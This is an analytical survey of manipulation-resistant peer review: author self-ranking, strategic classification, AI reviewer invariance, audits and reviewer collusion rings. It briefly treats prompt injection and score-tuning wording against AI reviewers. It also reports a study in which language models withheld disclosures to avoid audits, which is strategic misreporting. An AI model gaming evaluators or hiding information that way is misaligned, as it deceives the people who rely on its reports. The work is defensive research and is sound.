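Authors often know which of their papers is best, but they have an incentive to exaggerate if a conference asks how good each one is. The statistician Weijie Su designed the *Isotonic Mechanism* to use authors' knowledge of how their papers compare. Authors with several submissions rank them, and the mechanism adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

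Suppose an author ranks her papers 1, 2 and 3 in that order, from best to worst, and they receive scores of 6, 4 and 5. The scores for papers 2 and 3 contradict her ranking, so the mechanism gives both papers their average, and the adjusted scores are 6, 4.5 and 4.5. If the scores had fitted her ranking, the mechanism would have left them unchanged.

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an author does best by ranking honestly under three assumptions:

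- She knows the true order of her papers' quality.
- Each score equals the paper's true quality plus noise, and the noise is *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the papers' noise terms would not change their joint distribution. The noise may be positive on average, so reviewers can be generous as long as they are equally generous to all her papers.
- Her total benefit is the sum of U(score) over her papers, where U never falls as the score rises and is *convex*, so that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

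The mechanism changes an author's scores only by averaging them, so their total stays the same. A false ranking usually leads to more averaging, and an author with convex utility prefers her scores spread out. If the true scores are 6, 5 and 4 and there is no noise, an honest ranking leaves them unchanged, while the reverse ranking turns them into 5, 5 and 5. If her utility is the sum of the squared scores, it falls from 77 with the honest ranking to 75 with the reverse ranking.

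Su also proves that a ranking is the most detailed information an organizer can safely request in this way. Any question that gets honest answers under every convex U must consist of comparisons between pairs of papers.

Convexity is plausible for an author who hopes for a prize, since moving from a talk to an award matters more than moving from a poster to a talk. But it fails for an author who wants as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives an example with three papers of quality 2, −1 and −1, each of which needs a score of at least 0 to be accepted. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages the three scores to 0 and all three papers get in. The assumption matters less for prizes because U doesn't need to be convex if only an author's best paper counts,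 according to *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026).

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), an early paper on the mechanism, acknowledges that authors might also submit extra weak papers and rank them last. Suppose a real paper scores 5. If the weak one gets a lucky 6, both end up with 5.5, and if it gets a 2, the real paper keeps its 5. The extra paper can therefore only help the real one, and language models have made weak papers easy to produce.

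### The ICML 2023 experiment

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether authors' rankings contain useful information. Right after the submission deadline, they asked all ICML authors to rank their own papers and told them the rankings would not affect decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 submissions, about 40% of the total.

Nobody knows the papers' true quality, so the study took one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it with the mechanism, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. Most papers have several authors, who may rank them differently, so the study tried three ways of combining rankings. The simplest, which runs the mechanism once for each author and averages the results, reduced the mean squared error by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97. Two more complicated methods reduced it by 21% and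 19%, but they can guarantee honest rankings under certain conditions, which simple averaging generally can't.

These gains probably overstate what a conference would see, because a conference averages three or four scores per paper, which leaves less noise to remove than in a single score. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging scores across an author's papers. Even a random ranking would lead to some of this averaging, which reduces error if the papers are similar in quality. A comparison with random rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge adds.

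There is other evidence that authors know something about the quality of their papers. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest, though the average scores differed by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* also cites a follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), in which authors' top-ranked papers received twice as many citations over 16 months as their lowest-ranked ones. The pattern held for both accepted and rejected papers. Authors may promote their favorites more, but they had also ranked first 17 of the 22 papers that received more than 150 citations.

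The experiment couldn't test whether authors would stay honest if the rankings mattered. When asked, 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking, which leaves many who might not.

### The critics and the rejoinder

*Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and answers comments that statisticians and AI researchers published on the experiment. One objection is that the mechanism helps prolific authors most, because a longer ranking removes more noise. Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt worried about the effect on junior researchers and smaller institutions.

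The rejoinder proposes dividing each long list into blocks by topic and running the mechanism separately within each block. For the two authors who ranked 17 papers, the mean squared error was 2.16 without adjustment, 1.00 with the original mechanism and 1.35 with blocks. For authors with two papers, the figures were 2.55, 2.17 and 2.10. The blocks therefore narrow the gap in error between these two groups, and the overall reduction in error is still about 21%. Authors with one paper can't rank anything, but 77% of the 2023 submissions had at least one author with several papers.

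Critics also expected authors to rank strategically. An author might favor papers on which she is first author, or a student's paper if the student is looking for a job. She might rank a safe paper low to lift a borderline one over the threshold, as in the three-paper example. Because conferences are held every year, authors could learn such tricks by trial and error. Su and colleagues largely accept this criticism and concede that the mechanism may fail in practice even if the theorem is correct. They propose using the rankings only where little is at stake, and running experiments in which the rankings have real consequences.

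ICML 2026 adopted a cautious version in which ranking is optional. Area chairs see only a rough category for the size of the gap between a paper's adjusted and original scores, and can respond by rereading the reviews or recruiting another reviewer. They don't see whether the author's ranking would raise or lower the score, which makes it hard for authors to use the ranking to push a paper up. But the theorem doesn't cover this policy, because authors influence how much attention a paper gets rather than its score. The policy also uses simple averaging, the method without a general guarantee of honesty. Su and Su chose it because it reduced error most in the earlier studies, where authors had no reason to lie.

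### Ranking papers by their manipulated scores

If AI reviewers supply some of the scores, an author may be able to raise those scores through her wording. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality R, plus a shift b caused by her wording, plus exchangeable noise. This is Su's model with R + b in place of R. Su doesn't draw this conclusion, but his theorem implies that an author who knows the shifts and cares only about her scores does best to rank her papers by R + b.

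Suppose an author submits two papers of quality 6 and 5, and the wording of the second adds two points, so that without noise the scores are 6 and 7. If she ranks the papers by true quality, both get 6.5. If she ranks them by the shifted scores, they keep 6 and 7. With U as the square of the score, her total is 84.5 for the honest ranking and 85 for the other. She therefore does better by misreporting, although an honest ranking would have undone a little of the manipulation.

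The total is 13 in both cases, although the papers deserve 11. The mechanism never changes the total of an author's scores, so it can't remove points she gained by swaying reviewers, only move them between her papers. If she adds the same number of points to every paper, even an honest ranking doesn't correct the inflation.

The conclusion depends on her caring only about scores. Su has a second theorem for authors who value an extra point more on a better paper, but it doesn't apply if the shifts reverse the order of her papers. Suppose a point on the better paper in the example is worth 1.5 and a point on the other is worth 1. She then gets 16.25 from ranking by true quality and 16 from ranking by shifted scores, so she prefers to be honest. The theorem also fails if the manipulation works only some of the time, because the manipulated paper's scores are then noisier than the others, so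 the noise isn't exchangeable.

Human reviewers cause a milder version of the same problem. If they favor fashionable topics, authors do best to rank their fashionable papers higher. In the ICML experiment, Su and colleagues define a paper's true score as roughly the average that a thousand reviewers would give it, not as its scientific merit. With human reviewers, that average should at least be related to merit. But a thousand copies of one AI reviewer could all give a paper too high a score because of the same wording, and an author who has tried her drafts on that model will know roughly how many points the wording adds.

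Manipulation could also escape a warning system like ICML's if the system used AI scores. An author who manipulates the scores can rank her papers to match, leaving no discrepancy between the two. If she ranked by true quality instead, she would draw attention to her own manipulated paper. A co-author who doesn't know about the manipulation might still expose it by ranking honestly.

A conference could reduce the problem by adjusting only the human scores and keeping the AI scores separate. Authors would then do best to rank their papers by what human reviewers tend to like, and organizers could re-examine any paper whose AI score differs greatly from what its author's ranking suggests. An author who expected this check could still rank by the manipulated AI scores to avoid it, but if her utility is convex, this would usually worsen the adjustment of her human scores.

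## Theory of submissions written to please the evaluator

None of the rules described so far stops an author from rewriting her paper to suit a model. *Strategic classification*, the theory that applies to this case, studies decisions about people who can change how they look to the decision-maker.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with a school that notices that pupils whose parents own many books do better. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread. The paper models this as a game in which the evaluator first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant then sees the rule and alters her features if acceptance is worth more to her than the least effort or expense that would secure it. The evaluator wants to judge people by their original features, so it picks the rule that does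 this best after everyone has reacted.

Suppose a conference scores papers from 0 to 10 and wants to accept those that deserve more than 6. Authors can inflate a score with one unit of effort per point, and acceptance is worth two units of effort to them. If the conference sets the bar at 6, every paper that deserves more than 4 gets in. If it raises the bar to 8, only papers that deserve more than 6 can reach it with a worthwhile amount of effort. The decisions are now right, but a paper that deserves a 7 gets in only if its author inflates the score, and the conference rejects it if she is too honest to do so. Theorists use the term *social burden* for the least effort a qualified applicant needs to get in, as *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explains.

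Raising the bar works only if inflating a score takes a lot of effort, and about the same amount for everyone. If a language model cuts the effort to a tenth of a unit per point, two units of effort add 20 points, and any paper can reach any bar on the scale.

Costs also determine whether the evaluator can find a good rule efficiently. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is roughly the new version's value minus the old one's. They prove that for general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under separable costs, a change between any two versions must have zero cost in at least one direction. This fits papers badly, since adding experiments to a theoretical paper and adding theorems to an experimental one both take work.

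A conference could try to keep its evaluation rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who must estimate an unpublished rule from examples. An author who can test drafts on the model behind an AI reviewer is better placed to estimate the rule than these applicants.

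### Improving the paper or only its score

Some responses to a rule are welcome. If a conference rewards reliable results and authors repeat their experiments, science benefits. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which kinds of effort a rule can encourage. In their model, the evaluator sees only the features that result from people's effort, not how they spend their time.

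Suppose an AI reviewer rates papers on soundness and presentation. An hour of extra experiments raises the soundness rating by 2 points and the presentation rating by 1. An hour of tailoring the text to the reviewer raises the presentation rating by 3 and doesn't change the soundness rating. If the conference gives soundness more weight than presentation, experiments are the better use of an hour. But if tailoring also raises the soundness rating by 3, it raises both ratings more than experiments do, and no choice of weights can make experiments the better use of an hour.

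Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a simple weighted sum of features can encourage the desired effort if and only if authors can't swap that effort for another kind that produces better features. Changing the weights on a review form therefore helps only if the model's rating of soundness depends on something authors can't supply through wording.

Submitters with borderline papers are probably the most tempted to tune their text. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who choose between improvement, which reliably works, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. In every type of equilibrium it finds, applicants close to the threshold choose manipulation.

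### The invariance condition

Call whatever the conference wants to reward a paper's *merit*. This can include clear writing, if the conference values it. Let V(x) be all the versions of paper x that its author could produce at negligible cost without changing its merit. A scoring rule f gives her no reason to rewrite only if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in V(x).

If two versions of a paper score differently, the author does better to submit the one with the higher score. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves a strict version of this for agencies that score households partly on self-reported information. Without audits, a scoring rule removes the incentive to lie only if it ignores that information. A conference can't ignore what the author supplies, because that is the whole paper.

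Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that gives every paper a 5 satisfies it. The rule must also separate strong papers from weak ones, which is possible only if weak papers can't easily pass for strong ones. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) studies applicants who can each imitate only certain others. If everyone could imitate everyone, all applicants would send whichever report got the best outcome, and the evaluator would learn nothing.

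When authors can exaggerate only so much, a conference can screen out weak papers by raising its standard. Suppose weak papers can be made to look good and good papers can be made to look excellent, but weak papers can't be made to look excellent. A conference that accepts papers that look good will also accept weak ones. If it accepts only papers that look excellent, good papers can still get in through exaggeration, but weak ones can't. This stops working once authors can easily rewrite a paper more than once, because a weak paper can then be made to look good in the first rewrite and excellent in the second.

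Nobody can prove that a language model satisfies the invariance condition. The proof that a partition is impartial is short because the rule never uses a reviewer's report to rank papers on her own side. Software that checks formal mathematical proofs is similarly easy to vouch for because it ignores the prose around the proof. A language model processes all of the text, and its score results from billions of learned numbers that no known method can separate into those that respond to merit and those that respond to style. A proof would also need a formal definition of "same merit", and none exists.

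Researchers therefore rely on tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) checks whether a model gives the same score after a text is reformatted or paraphrased. *SANE* (2026), which automates such tests, points out that a model's overall agreement with human ratings doesn't show how it responds to particular changes in the text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains safety classifiers to treat paraphrases alike, but it uses another language model to decide which paraphrases keep the meaning.

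Passing these tests is weak protection against an author who searches for exceptions. If a conference tries 1,000 random rewrites and none changes a score, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such rewrites would change one. If the true figure is 0.1%, an author who tries 2,000 random rewrites on the same model has an 86% chance of finding at least one that changes the score.

### When manipulation pays

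If the rule isn't invariant, the conference has to make manipulation unprofitable. Let s be the chance that manipulation changes the decision in the author's favor, b the value of acceptance, c the cost of manipulating, p the chance of punishment and F the loss that punishment causes. Manipulation pays if

s · b > c + p · F.

Suppose acceptance is worth 100 and a forbidden act, such as prompt injection, raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 27%, about the average at ICML 2026, to 57%. Then s is 0.3 and the gain is 30. Suppose also that the act has a cost of 1, and that the conference catches 20% of attempts and rejects those papers. An author who is caught loses a 57% chance of acceptance, so F is 57. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 57 = 12.4, which is less than the gain, so the author benefits from the attempt on average. To deter it, the conference would have to catch at least 51% of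 attempts or raise F above 145, for instance by also rejecting the author's other papers and barring her from the next conference.

Now suppose she rewords the paper in ways that raise the model's score. This raises her chance of acceptance by only five percentage points, for a gain of 5 at a cost of 1. But rewording looks like ordinary editing, so p, the probability that she is penalized, is now close to zero. If p is 0.001, even a ruinous penalty of 1,000 adds only 1 to the expected cost, which brings it to 2, still less than the gain of 5.

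Trying harder to catch rewording would hurt honest authors. Suppose 5,000 of ICML's 24,661 papers had tuned wording, and a detector flagged 20% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 1,000 tuned papers and 393 innocent ones. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an author cares about how much tuning *increases* her risk of punishment, which here is only 18 percentage points.

There may also be no bad intent to punish. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) studies changes in presentation that sway AI agents without making the choice noticeably worse for humans, and notes that these changes can arise through imitation or by accident. Etsy listings created after ChatGPT's release contained more information that a machine could use to predict which products an AI agent would pick. The increase was over 40% of the maximum possible, but it doesn't show how many sellers intended it.

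The conference can therefore do little about rewording except reduce s, which in this example would have to fall below one percentage point. It could give AI scores less weight, let them lower a paper's result but never raise it, or use a model that responds less to wording. Controlled experiments have measured how far rewording moves AI scores, though s also depends on how often such a shift changes a decision. A submission fee wouldn't help, because honest authors would pay it too.

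If every author rewords, the gains largely cancel out because the number of places stays the same. But any author who stopped would fall behind, so they all keep putting effort into it.

### What audits can and can't deter

Audits raise p for claims that somebody can check, such as whether an experiment gives the reported result. Estornell and colleagues consider k places, B audits and a fine worth c times a place, on top of losing the place itself. Honesty is safe whenever

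(1 + c) · B/k ≥ 1.

ICML could have deterred false claims in 2026 by auditing a random tenth of its 6,552 accepted papers and imposing a fine worth nine acceptances on those caught. Without the fine, it would have had to audit every accepted paper.

The organizers should choose papers for audit in a way that authors can't influence. When a fixed threshold decides who gets a place, Estornell and colleagues prove that it is best to audit with equal probability everyone who could have gained by lying, because an uneven policy makes some lies safer than others. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how language models respond to different audit rules. When disclosing more raised the chance of an audit and the model could see the payoffs, it nearly always disclosed nothing, but it nearly always told the truth when audits didn't depend on the report. A conference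 that audited only the papers with the boldest claims might likewise lead authors to make their claims sound less bold.

Conferences may be unwilling to impose penalties worth nine acceptances. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how many checks honesty requires when there is a limit on penalties. In their example, students mark their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher gives everyone who reports γ or less a grade of γ without checking, and checks a higher report t with probability

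(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where −ξ is the lowest grade a cheat can receive. With γ at 0.5, a student who reports 0.9 faces a 44% chance of a check if the worst penalty is a zero, and 21% if it is −1. In both cases, a cheat can expect exactly 0.5, which she could have had without lying. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this family without either punishing some honest students or giving others a reason to lie.

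These figures assume that checks never make mistakes. Meir and colleagues find the problem much harder when checks can be wrong, and judgments that a paper's style is too ingratiating would be wrong very often. Audits are therefore useful against false results but not against flattering prose.

### Rewriting every paper into a standard form

Since rewording can't be punished, some proposals change what the AI reviewer reads. The most direct is to have one model first rewrite every submission in the same plain style. If all versions of a paper came out as exactly the same text, the invariance condition would hold however the reviewer responded to it.

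But the model that does the rewriting also reads the author's words, so the conference would now need a proof about that model. The model may also change what the paper claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Better prompts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Most of the models were small, so the best current ones may do better.

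In peer review, this would make it harder to distinguish an author who writes that a method may help from one who writes that it does. The careful author would also be making a claim her evidence doesn't support, and a reviewer might mark her down for it.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models decide complaints, describes a test that a conference could copy. It takes 500 complaints, each written in 36 ways, and has a model rewrite them in a plain style to see whether the differences in outcome disappear. It also strengthens and weakens the facts in 200 complaints and measures how much their effect on the outcome survives the rewriting. If the gap in outcome between strong and weak facts were 2 points before rewriting and 1.5 after, 75% of the effect would have survived. A conference should want rewriting to remove the effect of style while preserving close to 100% of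 the effect of facts.

Rewriting submissions in a standard form can't correct a model that misjudges their content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. The model still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. A faithful rewrite also preserves an author's choices about which results to report and which rival methods to compare with hers.

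*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) leaves the submission unchanged and uses a second model to warn the judge about features such as padding. This avoids distorting it, but the judge still reads the original wording and may not discount the padding by the right amount.

A stricter approach is to discard the prose and score only a list of checkable claims. Wording would then matter much less, but the score would no longer reflect originality or importance, which nobody can check in the same way. Authors could also pad the list by splitting one result into ten small claims. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) suggests asking authors to name one primary claim and a plan for verifying it, which would remove most of the benefit of padding.

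### Separating the text from the evidence that settles the outcome

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes a way to use what paid advisers write without letting them influence how they are judged. For example, a contractor might recommend a plan for moving a company's software to a new system. The company may follow the plan, but the contractor's pay should depend on evidence that the contractor didn't write, such as hidden tests or a later audit. Della Penna calls this separation *settlement factorization*.

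The first step turns each report into an official record of claims, forecasts and sources. To meet the invariance condition, this step must give faithful paraphrases the same record. The company can use all the records to make its decision. It then evaluates each adviser separately, without using that adviser's report.

In practice, some influence leaks through. Let ε be the largest difference that leakage or bias can make to the probability of any evaluation result, and let L be the gap between the highest and lowest payment. Della Penna proves that ε reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε, and that in the worst case it reduces it by exactly that much. Honesty is therefore safe if

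γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is how much more an honest adviser earns when ε is zero, and D is what she could gain by steering the decision itself.

Suppose payments range from 0 to 100, γ is 10 and D is 4. Then ε must stay below 3%. If ε is 6%, it can reduce the payoff from honesty by up to 12, which is more than the 10 that honesty earns. Doubling all payments makes this worse, because honesty then earns 20 but the reduction can reach 24. Random audits help. If just over half of the evaluations, chosen at random, used only outside evidence, the effective ε would fall from 6% to below 3%.

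For a conference, the main problem is D. Authors mostly want acceptance, which is the decision itself, and settlement factorization deliberately lets their text influence that decision. Settlement factorization would protect a conference only if outside evidence decided which papers got in, or if authors stood to lose a lot when such evidence arrived later. Benchmarks for AI models come close to the first case because hidden test questions determine a model's score however its developer describes it, but most papers have no equivalent of a hidden test.

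Della Penna also warns that the decision and the evaluation aren't independent if the same model handles both, even with separate prompts. The scheme doesn't prevent collusion or stop one person from posing as several advisers.

### Rewarding facts that someone can check

Penalties alone don't give people who manipulate an evaluator a better alternative. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) addresses this problem for AI search engines, which answer questions and cite web pages. Owners rewrite their pages to attract citations, often by adding unsupported claims. The paper's mechanism, VCR, compares each rewritten page with its earlier version. It penalizes patterns typical of manipulation, but gives credit, up to a cap, for each fact that the earlier version supports and the new one makes more prominent. For example, a page about earphones can earn credit for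 highlighting an 8-hour battery life, but not for adding "industry-leading". The search engine then reads the pages with the best combined scores first.

In a simulated shopping test with a Gemini model, the published figures imply that rewriting would have raised the pages' visibility by about 19% without a defense and by only 2% with VCR. Removing suspicious pages cut the pages' visibility to about half its original level. VCR needed both its penalty and its credit. Page owners exploited the credit when there was no penalty, and the defense achieved almost nothing without the credit. VCR lost some of its advantage when the owners knew the rule, but it still did much better than a defense that only penalized them.

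On the study's main measure, VCR scores an average of 12.1 points higher than the best alternative, but the measure is hard to interpret. It adds the share of visibility that the defense removes to the change in visibility compared with the original page. This sum is positive only if the rewrites would have gained visibility with no defense, so a high score partly reflects what the owners chose to write. Language models rated the pages written under VCR slightly higher than those written under the next best defense (0.760 against 0.741).

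VCR would be hard to use in peer review because it treats the earlier version as the standard of truth. A new page has no earlier version, so it can be penalized but can't earn credit. The same would be true of most submissions. An author could supply her data or laboratory notes as the "original", but she would then control both sides of the comparison. When Xu, Guo and Xiong let simulated page owners create supporting pages for their own claims, many fabrications went undetected.

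A theorem in the study also helps explain why rewording is so hard to punish. In a simplified model, the best penalty shrinks as the signs of manipulation become more correlated with quality, and eventually reaches zero. For example, if strong papers tend to be polished, a conference that penalizes polish will reject some of its best submissions.

### Using AI to verify instead of imitate

You et al. argue that conferences should use AI mainly to check evidence, not to imitate human reviews or predict human scores. In their model, authors divide their effort between research and appearance. If reviewers verify a share q of the work and judge the rest by appearance, effort spent on appearance returns (1 − q)γ, where γ is its return when reviewers verify nothing. Authors stop doing real research if this return is at least as high as the return on the first bit of research effort.

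Suppose research returns 10 points per unit of effort at first, falling steadily to 2 as an author devotes all her effort to it. Appearance returns γ = 12 points per unit without verification, so she works only on appearance. If reviewers verify half of the work, appearance returns 6, and she divides her effort equally between the two. She puts all her effort into research only if they verify at least five sixths of the work.

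The paper also gives a formula for the correlation between papers' scores and their true value:

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the errors in unverified judgments divided by the variance of true value. With q at one half and r at 1, the correlation is 0.89. But this formula fits a conference that half-verifies every paper. If reviewers fully verify a random half of the papers and judge the others by appearance, which is how the paper introduces its model, the square should disappear and the correlation is only 0.82.

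Under the proposal, AI would link each main claim to its evidence, run the submitted code, repeat experiments with different random settings and look for conditions where a result fails. Conferences would also audit a random sample of accepted papers. You et al. acknowledge the objection that scientific truth isn't observable during review, which makes human judgments the best available guide. They reply that a model trained to match those judgments will also learn to reward appearance.

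Verification comes closer to satisfying the invariance condition than any AI review that scores the prose, because good writing can't change the result of rerunning an experiment. But a model would still read the author's documentation while deciding which claims to test and what the results mean, so the writing could influence those decisions. Conferences could reduce this risk by fixing the tests in advance and having ordinary software compare the numbers.

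Even perfect verification wouldn't establish how much a result matters. An audit can expose an incorrect result, but a correct, minor one passes however grandly the author describes it. Its importance still has to be judged, and if a language model does the judging, the author can try to influence it through her wording.

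## Models and simulations of collusion rings, and tests of detection

A strategyproof rule ensures that nobody gains by misreporting alone, but it doesn't stop people from trading favors. In the earlier example of four authors in two pairs, Ana could get in by exchanging top scores with Carla, who is in the other pair. Under the rule, Carla risks nothing by inflating Ana's score, because it can't affect Carla's own paper. If all four papers competed for the same two places, Carla might lose her own place by helping Ana. Aziz and colleagues count it as an advantage of strategyproof rules that they don't favor people who know how to manipulate, but such rules may still favor people who can find a partner to collude with.

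### Strangers who advertise for partners

Most earlier research on collusion rings assumes that members already know and trust each other. Xing and Brian describe a newer practice, in which reviewers advertise on public social platforms for "bidding teammates". A typical post names a conference and subject area and offers to trade bids, on the understanding that whoever is assigned the other's paper will give it a high score. Xing and Brian paraphrase three such threads and report that new posts appear every submission cycle. Some people who replied worried about being reported.

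Three threads can't show how common the practice is, but at least one conference takes it seriously. AAAI (2026) wrote to its community that it had received reports and supporting evidence suggesting that people were coordinating their bids outside the conference system.

Strangers have little reason to trust each other, which raises the question of why these deals hold together at all.

### Why a single deal should fall apart

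Xing and Brian model a deal between two strangers as a game with four stages:

1. **Recruitment.** Ana posts an offer, and the conference might notice it and punish her.
2. **Exchange.** One partner has to be the first to reveal which paper is hers. This gives the other partner evidence to report her with.
3. **Bidding.** Each partner decides whether to bid on the other's paper. Neither can see the other's bids.
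4. **Reviewing.** A partner who gets the other's paper writes either an inflated review or an honest one.

The last stage determines the rest. Suppose an inflated review is worth 100 to the author who receives it. Writing one takes extra effort worth 40, because it has to convince the other reviewers and the area chair. The writer also faces an 8% chance of detection and a penalty of 500, which is an expected cost of another 40. If Ana and Ben get each other's papers, Ana's payoffs are:

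| | Ben inflates | Ben is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ana inflates | 20 | −80 |
| Ana is honest | 100 | 0 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is better off by 80 if she writes an honest review. This is true however much she values an acceptance, because her paper benefits from Ben's review, not from the one she writes. Ben is in the same position. Both would rather they both inflate than both be honest, but neither has a reason to inflate, even if the other has already done so. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

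If both partners foresee this, neither wastes a bid on the other's paper, so nobody has a reason to reveal a paper or post an offer. Xing and Brian prove that this is the only equilibrium when the partners meet just once. Since people do post offers, either something outside the single round enforces the deals, or some people keep promises to strangers even when they gain nothing by it.

### How repetition holds a deal together

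Xing and Brian favor the first explanation. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so Ana will know if Ben reviewed hers honestly. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, so she can refuse to help him next time. The recruitment groups also last from one conference to the next, and members can warn each other about someone who broke a deal.

In the repeated version of the game, partners cooperate until one of them gets the other's paper and reviews it honestly, after which they never cooperate again. Let δ be the weight that a partner gives to the next round relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. Xing and Brian conclude that cooperation can last if δ is at least

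(dπ + c)/b + k/(ρb).

Here d is the chance of detection, π is the penalty, c is the effort of writing an inflated review and b is the benefit of receiving one. The first term is the expected penalty plus the effort, divided by the benefit. In the second term, k is what a reviewer gives up by using a bid on the partner's paper, and ρ is the chance that this bid secures the assignment.

Suppose a bid costs 2 and succeeds a quarter of the time. In each round, Ana expects a benefit of 25 and a cost of 22 (0.25 × 80 + 2), so the threshold is 22/25, or 0.88. Xing and Brian set δ at 0.85 on average, so this deal fails. At that δ, Ana earns 3 per round by cooperating, which adds up to 20 over all future rounds, but she earns 25 immediately by cheating.

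Now suppose a language model reduces the effort of writing the review from 40 to 8:

| | Written by hand | Machine-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per inflated review | 40 | 8 |
| Expected sanction | 40 | 40 |
| Cost per round | 22 | 14 |
| Threshold for δ | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Value of cooperating | 20 | 73 |
| Value of cheating | 25 | 25 |

The deal now holds, even though the detection rate, the penalties and the value of an acceptance haven't changed. To break it, the conference would have to detect 13.8% of inflated reviews, up from 7.4% when reviewers wrote them by hand.

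The formula probably makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it spreads the 48 in effort and expected sanctions over all rounds, including those in which Ana doesn't get Ben's paper. Once she has the paper, an honest review saves her the full 48, not a quarter of it. If we require her to cooperate even then, the machine-assisted threshold rises from 0.56 to about 0.81, so the deal still holds at 0.85, but only narrowly.

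Xing and Brian also simulated 20,000 agents who differed in how much they valued an acceptance and the future. When the effort of writing an inflated review equaled 40% of its average benefit, as it might for a review written by hand, 68.2% of the agents could sustain collusion. At 8%, the level chosen to represent machine assistance, 91.9% could, and with no effort, 95.2% could. As effort fell from 40% to zero, the optimal number of partners per person rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

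The formula already implies that colluders benefit when reviews take less effort, so the simulation mainly adds an estimate of how much. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Nobody measured the two effort levels, and the share for handwritten reviews ranged from 52% to 87% when Xing and Brian varied how much agents differed in the value they placed on an acceptance. The 68.2% and 91.9% are therefore not estimates of how many real reviewers collude or would be willing to.

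Even so, language models probably make these deals easier to keep. A ban on AI-written reviews would do little to change that, because people already breaking the rules against collusion have no special reason to obey a rule about how they write.

Partners also need to trust each other enough to start. Suppose Ana loses 300 if she reveals her paper to someone who reports her, and a lasting partnership is worth 73 to her. She should reveal her paper only if at least 300/373, or about 80%, of the people who answer are genuine. Conferences could reduce that share by planting fake partners. Xing and Brian mention this option but don't recommend it, since the conference would be deceiving its own volunteers. They suggest that conferences instead announce that they monitor public recruitment groups and punish people who post in them.

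### Telling bad luck from betrayal

Ana can see whether Ben reviewed her paper honestly, but she can't see whether he bid on it. If he isn't assigned the paper, he may have bid unsuccessfully, or he may not have bid at all while still benefiting from her help. A cap on the probability of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper, the defense described in the section on assignment, makes these two cases harder to tell apart.

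In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, members of a ring that combined several tactics got the papers they wanted 67.3% of the time. Random assignment with a cap reduced this to 31.1%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their affinity. Xing and Brian point out that the cap also makes it harder for partners in a ring to police each other, an effect that the usual argument for the cap leaves out.

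Suppose Ana decides to leave if Ben fails to get her paper a certain number of times in a row. If that number is too high, Ben will do better by never bidding. In the simulation, the highest number that avoided this was five, with or without the cap. If the number is too low, she will abandon an honest accomplice who was just unlucky. To keep the chance of such a losing streak below 10%, the number has to be at least three without the cap and seven with it. She can therefore choose three, four or five without the cap, but no number works with it.

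This result depends on the choice of 10%. With the cap, an honest accomplice has a 15.5% chance of missing five rounds in a row, and partners who accept that risk can still use a five-round rule.

Even without the cap, colluders who only bid on each other's papers succeeded just 31.2% of the time. By the same reasoning, they shouldn't be able to police each other at today's conferences, yet people still advertise for partners. Real colluders may accept more bad luck than the model allows, have other ways to check on each other, or not think this far ahead. The cap is still useful because it halves the success rate of the strongest attack, but conferences shouldn't count on it to destroy trust between partners.

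If the cap works partly through distrust, organizers should announce it, because Ana can wonder whether Ben's excuse is true only if she knows that honest bids often fail.

A ban on two people reviewing each other's papers had much less effect. It reduced the success rate of simple pairs from 31.2% to 25.7% and that of the strongest attack from 67.3% to 66.5%. Often only one partner is assigned to review the other's paper, and the ban allows this.

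### What a ring gains

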